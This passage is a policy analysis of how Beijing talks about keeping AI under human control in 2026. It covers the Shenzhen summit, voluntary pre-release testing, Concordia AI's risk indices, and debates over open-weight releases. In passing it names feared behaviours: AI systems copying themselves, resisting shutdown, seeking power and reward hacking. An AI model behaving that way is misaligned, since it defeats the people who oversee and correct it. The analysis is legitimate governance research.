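The date is another reason for caution, because *Qiushi* published the warning three days before Xi was due to meet Trump, when Beijing had an interest in appearing serious about AI safety. However, the article is in Chinese, in a journal that Party officials read, and its section on American behaviour is not conciliatory, which suggests that the editors' main aim was not to reassure Washington.

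A more modest interpretation is that the Party's most authoritative journal now accepted extinction as a subject, provided that the author did not call for costly measures in response. Officials who want stricter testing could now quote *Qiushi* as well as Chinese scientists, but they would still need a decision from the leadership to order a company to stop.

### Guardrails in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met for the third time that year on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Thibodeau reports, Trump announced that they planned "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump also said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

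The Chinese account is much less detailed. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, between crime and illegal immigration on one side and Taiwan on the other. Xi said the two countries should improve communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal. The article does not mention guardrails, superintelligence or military decisions, and the only new agreement it reports is a plan to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

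The difference matters because both governments' accounts of the 2024 meeting in Lima included human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, while only the American account of Shenzhen includes the promise about military decisions. That promise could cover far more than the Lima agreement, since armies make many decisions that don't involve nuclear weapons, but keeping humans "involved" might mean as little as having an officer approve a list of targets that an AI has chosen.

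Beijing may have left out the guardrails because officials had not settled the details, and the action plan could still include them. Trump may also have described a friendly conversation as an agreement. Until one of the governments says what the guardrails would forbid, mention of them is weak evidence that either has accepted a limit on AI.

The two leaders disagreed in public about international rules. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the meeting, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi looked more cautious than Trump, although he did not offer to slow Chinese development. Beijing risks little by asking for coordination while Washington opposes binding rules.

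Washington tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new curbs would test the friendlier relationship. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

### December

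On 1 December *People's Daily* published an article on making AI safe and controllable, which *Qiushi*'s website reposted. Its author, Zhang Hongshi, heads the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, a provincial research institute. He builds the article around Xi's July speech and lists "system loss of control" among the derivative risks, as a cause of harm to public safety. He does not mention human survival, though *Qiushi* had done so two weeks earlier.

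One provincial scholar's article suggests that Qing Yuan's sentence had not yet become a standard phrase, since Chinese officials and scholars usually repeat those quickly, but it can't show that the Party has dropped the subject. Zhang is more practical than Qing Yuan. He wants regulators to monitor high-risk systems closely and control which ones may enter the market, with human operators ready to take over when a system fails. He also asks for regular emergency drills and a "negative list" specifying the safety red lines for developers.

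## Why does Beijing talk about control, and has the talk changed what it does?

By December 2026 Xi, TC260 and *Qiushi* had all warned that AI might escape control, but no known Chinese rule required developers to test for this before releasing a model. A few companies had delayed or weakened models that were good at hacking. The government still let them publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

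There are four main explanations for why Chinese officials talk about control. They may have come to believe the danger is real, or they may want to raise China's standing abroad. By "control" they may mostly mean the Party's control of information and society. Or their concern may be rising because Chinese models are catching up with American ones. Several of these explanations could be true at once, since ministries, diplomats and Party leaders want different things.

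### Officials believe the danger is real

The best evidence that Beijing believes what it says about control is in texts written for Chinese officials and engineers, such as Xi's January speech to the Politburo and TC260's frameworks. Sheehan and Singer thought Beijing might be "giving real weight" to what had mostly been symbolic talk about safety by working out technical countermeasures. Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, concluded that the authorities consider the risk of AI escaping human oversight serious enough to plan for.

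Planning takes little effort, however, and officials can plan for dangers they consider remote. CAICT, for example, ranked loss of control below data leaks. In the report on the Shanghai conference, Alvin Wang Graylin predicts that proposals built around loss of control are unlikely to win support in Beijing. He expects more from proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from using AI. His co-author Paul Triolo saw a "major evolution in thinking" since 2025, but he was describing the safety community more than the regulators.

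### Safety language wins standing abroad

Talking about safety helps Beijing persuade other countries to join its new AI organisation, buy Chinese technology and see China as a responsible partner in talks with Washington. It also helps in the argument over chips. Several people told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power, because laboratories that lack it test less thoroughly.

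Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, finds that Beijing is often reluctant to endorse commitments made outside its preferred forums. China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, and that month it refused to endorse a document on "human-centric" military AI that dozens of countries supported. In early 2026, China and the United States both declined to join another declaration on military AI. Beijing would probably have signed more of these if it cared only about its image.

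The diplomatic explanation is weaker for texts that few foreigners read. It is also compatible with sincerity, since a government can gain prestige by expressing a fear it really has.

### "Control" means the Party's control

Wang calls information control a "core design requirement" of Chinese AI governance. The 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. Leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Taiwan and Xi, or give state-approved answers. The effects can extend abroad, as when a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen model repeated Beijing's preferred narratives and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

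This is strong evidence because the rules are binding and companies obey them. But the rules govern what chatbots say, while TC260's newer warnings are about systems that copy themselves or resist interruption, and censoring a model does not stop it from copying itself.

Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Even an official who cares only about keeping the Party in power has good reason to fear AI that nobody can control, and could take the same precautions as someone who fears for humanity.

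### Chinese models are catching up

Xiaomeng Lu argues in DigiChina's forum that while Chinese models lagged, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of foundation models (large general-purpose models that companies build products on) as a distant concern. They thought regulating applications was enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, Lu says, Beijing's rhetoric is more "forward-leaning". Eric Xu's remark that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks" fits this account.

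Part of Lu's argument concerns China's standing abroad, since a country that wants to lead in AI has to engage with fears that other countries share. Lu does not claim that officials have become sincere, and leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic" and whether action will follow.

Lu's explanation accounts better for why the idea became prominent and reached higher-ranking officials than for why it first appeared. In September 2024, the standards committee TC260 described an AI that copies itself and seeks power. That was four months before DeepSeek's reasoning model showed that China was closer to the frontier than most people had thought. Xi did not speak publicly of loss of control in AI until July 2026.

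It is also unclear how far Chinese models are behind American ones. The consensus in Silicon Valley is roughly six months, according to Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China was two years behind because it had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

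The four explanations lead to different expectations about conduct.

| Main reason for the talk | What Beijing would probably do | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Require tests for loss of control, even at a cost to Chinese companies | Let companies publish powerful models without such tests |
| Standing abroad | Make speeches, join dialogues, publish in English | Accept costly limits that foreigners never hear about |
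| The Party's control | Require content tests and registration | Make rules about self-copying or resisting shutdown |
| Catching up | Act more as models improve, starting with abilities they already have | Treat weak and strong models alike |

### Testing before release is mostly voluntary

Public chatbots must pass a government review, but the compulsory tests mainly cover content. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan has said that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find what harm it can do. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, she said the regulation depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

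China has people who could run compulsory tests. Triolo says the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the country's most capable evaluator of frontier models, but he finds little public evidence that it can demand access to other developers' models before release or that its findings affect regulators' decisions. The lab would also have a conflict of interest, because it builds models that compete with the ones it would test. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards let developers commission outside assessments, which leaves the choice to the developer.

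Voluntary promises are common. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* mentions 13 Chinese companies that signed commitments on the safety of AI agents. But in 2025 AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories of the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was "patchy", so the problem was partly the commitments themselves.

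Regulators move faster when a product is already causing trouble. After OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread among ordinary Chinese users, the national computer emergency centre issued separate guidance for users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 then drafted a guide that covers the agent's use from installation to removal.

The lack of compulsory tests is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the United States has no settled system either. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the American government's new evaluations as voluntary, contested and incomplete, and says no single American institution is clearly in charge of decisions about releasing models. It describes a similar problem in China. In August Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research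 into broader AI legislation, which could eventually make some tests compulsory.

### What Chinese developers publish

Chinese developers disclose little about extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine AI companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and neither did two Western companies, xAI and Mistral.

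Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, so Chinese companies are not the only ones without a convincing plan for a system that could escape control. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and may grade harshly, but that would affect American companies too.

Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. There are exceptions. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a plan for managing frontier risks, along with test results. By October 2026, Concordia AI was reporting on a new safety department at ByteDance and on DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly.

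### The Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI runs its own tests because companies disclose so little. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitor covers models from 15 developers, including Chinese and American ones, and gives each model a separate "risk index" for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models are among the most capable but had consistently low indices in the 2025 results, so the index evidently reflects safeguards as well as dangerous abilities.

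Those results, in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, are the baseline for the 2026 reports. Over the preceding year, the highest index that any model had reached rose by:

- 31% for cyberattacks;
- 38% for biological risks;
- 17% for chemical risks;
- 50% for loss of control.

These figures track the highest risk score so far, which can't fall. If the previous record for loss of control had been 40, a 50% rise would put the new one at 60, even if every other model had become safer. Cyber risk in DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models, for instance, peaked early and then declined.

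In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in the first quarter, while safety against loss of control "stagnates". One would expect this if developers work hardest on the harms that regulators and customers already complain about.

Concordia AI's next update was more alarming. It launched version 2.0 of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July, and on 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase could come from changes to the platform rather than to the models. The index is also not a probability, so tripling it would not mean that extinction is three times as likely. Still, the rise suggests that official talk of human control had not yet made the models measurably easier to control.

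### A delayed model and a weakened one

On 14 August 2026 Zhipu AI (Z.ai) said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks. *Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. Only selected security partners got early access.

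Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, which helps defenders if they fix the flaws before attackers use them.

Zhipu's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and calls the ability "emergent". But Axios reports that Zhipu had deliberately let the model practise such tasks, so the company seems to have been surprised only by how well the training worked. Even so, a developer that misjudges a model's ability to hack could also misjudge its ability to copy itself.

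After the two-week delay, Zhipu published the weights under a licence that lets people use and modify them freely. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. The delay gave defenders a head start, but Zhipu had no control over what anyone did with the model after its release.

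Moonshot took a different approach in October by curbing the hacking abilities of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on one test from 90.5% to 81%. The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November.

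Both companies acted against misuse by people, but neither is known to have held back a model because it resisted shutdown or tried to copy itself.

### Open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. Cheung and Wang note that neither the developer nor a regulator can trace the weights after people have modified them and passed them on. Users have already made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

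Beijing could have stopped the open release of models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 but did not, so Webster concludes that officials did not see it as an unacceptable risk. Yet American and British government testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

Open weights have large benefits for China. Developers around the world improve the models for free, which makes up for some of China's shortage of chips, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to the models. Banks, ministries and the army can run an open model offline on secret data, without depending on a supplier that might cut them off. Open weights therefore give the state more control, if control means independence from foreign suppliers.

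An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such a model changes little, because few people have the computing power to threaten China with it and the United States already has stronger ones. This is a reasonable answer to fears about a hostile government, but it is less reassuring about criminals who can rent computers, and it doesn't address a model that causes harm against its user's wishes.

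Several Chinese experts gave Webster another reason for calm. They said American models are ahead, so any extraordinary danger should appear in the United States first, and Beijing could then block the next Chinese release. This would work only if the Americans noticed the danger and disclosed it in time. Blocking a release would also do nothing about models already published, and a six-month lead is short compared with the years China has spent considering an AI law.

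The policy may be changing. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that in July the commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options that went as far as barring public release. Chen Bing, a law professor, has proposed three tiers: ordinary models would need only a filing, frontier models would need a security assessment, and the most sensitive would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

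On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through an online service, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). That distinction would make sense for safety, because a company can switch off a service but not a downloaded model.

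The criteria in China's draft export controls suggest a purpose other than keeping AI under human control. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government affairs or key infrastructure. Chinese analysts quoted in the article speak of national security and of keeping core technologies from leaving the country. Neither ban would cover a model trained on public data, even if it were very good at escaping supervision.

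Six days later, an account affiliated with state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Open release therefore continues, but the state now checks some models before release.

### Which explanations fit

The Party's wish to control information best explains the compulsory rules, but not why regulators have asked developers to detect and block misbehaving agents, or why TC260 worries about AI improving itself.

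Lu's explanation fits the order of events in 2026 fairly well. Companies first acted on hacking, an ability that Chinese models had just acquired, and Zhipu delayed its model when that ability rose sharply. But the companies took these steps themselves, perhaps to protect their reputations, and no one has shown that the government ordered either step. Lawfare published a prediction that regulators will eventually restrict very capable open models because hackers will use them in ways that embarrass the Party. If that happens, it will seem to confirm both Lu's explanation and the one about the Party's control.

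The record is evidence against a strong version of the first explanation, because officials who thought extinction was a serious possibility within a few years would be unlikely to allow permanent releases without a test for loss of control. They may hold a weaker belief, that the danger is real but distant, or that the Americans will face it first. This belief is very hard to distinguish from the concern Lu describes, because seeing Chinese models improve could lead officials to believe in the danger.

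The diplomatic explanation fits almost everything Beijing has done, so it is hard to test. Speeches, incident channels and cautious joint statements are about as easy to produce whether or not the people behind them are worried. Better evidence of concern would be Beijing blocking a profitable Chinese model because it evaded supervision in a test, especially if Beijing didn't announce the decision to foreigners.

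### Selective quotation and closed doors

Readers who rely only on collections of quotations can get opposite impressions of Beijing's position. MIRI compiled its memo to show that China wants to coordinate on AI, while Wang set out to show that Beijing's proposals strengthen state power. Both quote the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, but MIRI chose its support for an international institution, and Wang chose its demand that companies respect other countries' sovereignty and laws. Neither quoted the clause that AI should always remain under human control.

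MIRI updated its memo on 13 October 2026, adding TC260's September warning about self-improvement. It left out the foreign ministry's complaint about "fearmongering" from the same week. Wang, writing in March, does not discuss TC260's passages on loss of control, which had been public since 2024. Neither MIRI nor Wang hides why they chose the material they did, and most of the documents are available in full, so readers can check quotations from them in context.

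Translations can be checked in the same way, but even a correct one may mislead readers who don't know a phrase's history. Many foreigners took Xi's July call to "encourage open source and openness" as a promise to keep publishing model weights. Webster traces the phrase to a 2017 government plan, written before the technology behind today's chatbots had spread. At that time, it meant sharing software and research more generally.

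Internal deliberations are harder to check. Laboratory leaders told Graylin in July that the government was not pressing them to close their models, although the commerce ministry had reportedly just discussed closing models with three companies. He suggests three possible reasons: the laboratories had not yet heard, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than the reports implied. The October draft makes the third more plausible, since it did not end open release.

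Webster's more basic objection is that asking why Beijing has not stopped open releases assumes it had reason to. He compares this to American scholars who kept asking why China had not become a democracy. His warning against measuring China by foreign expectations is fair. But Xi himself has demanded that AI "always" remain under human control, so asking how open releases fit with that demand does not impose a foreign standard.
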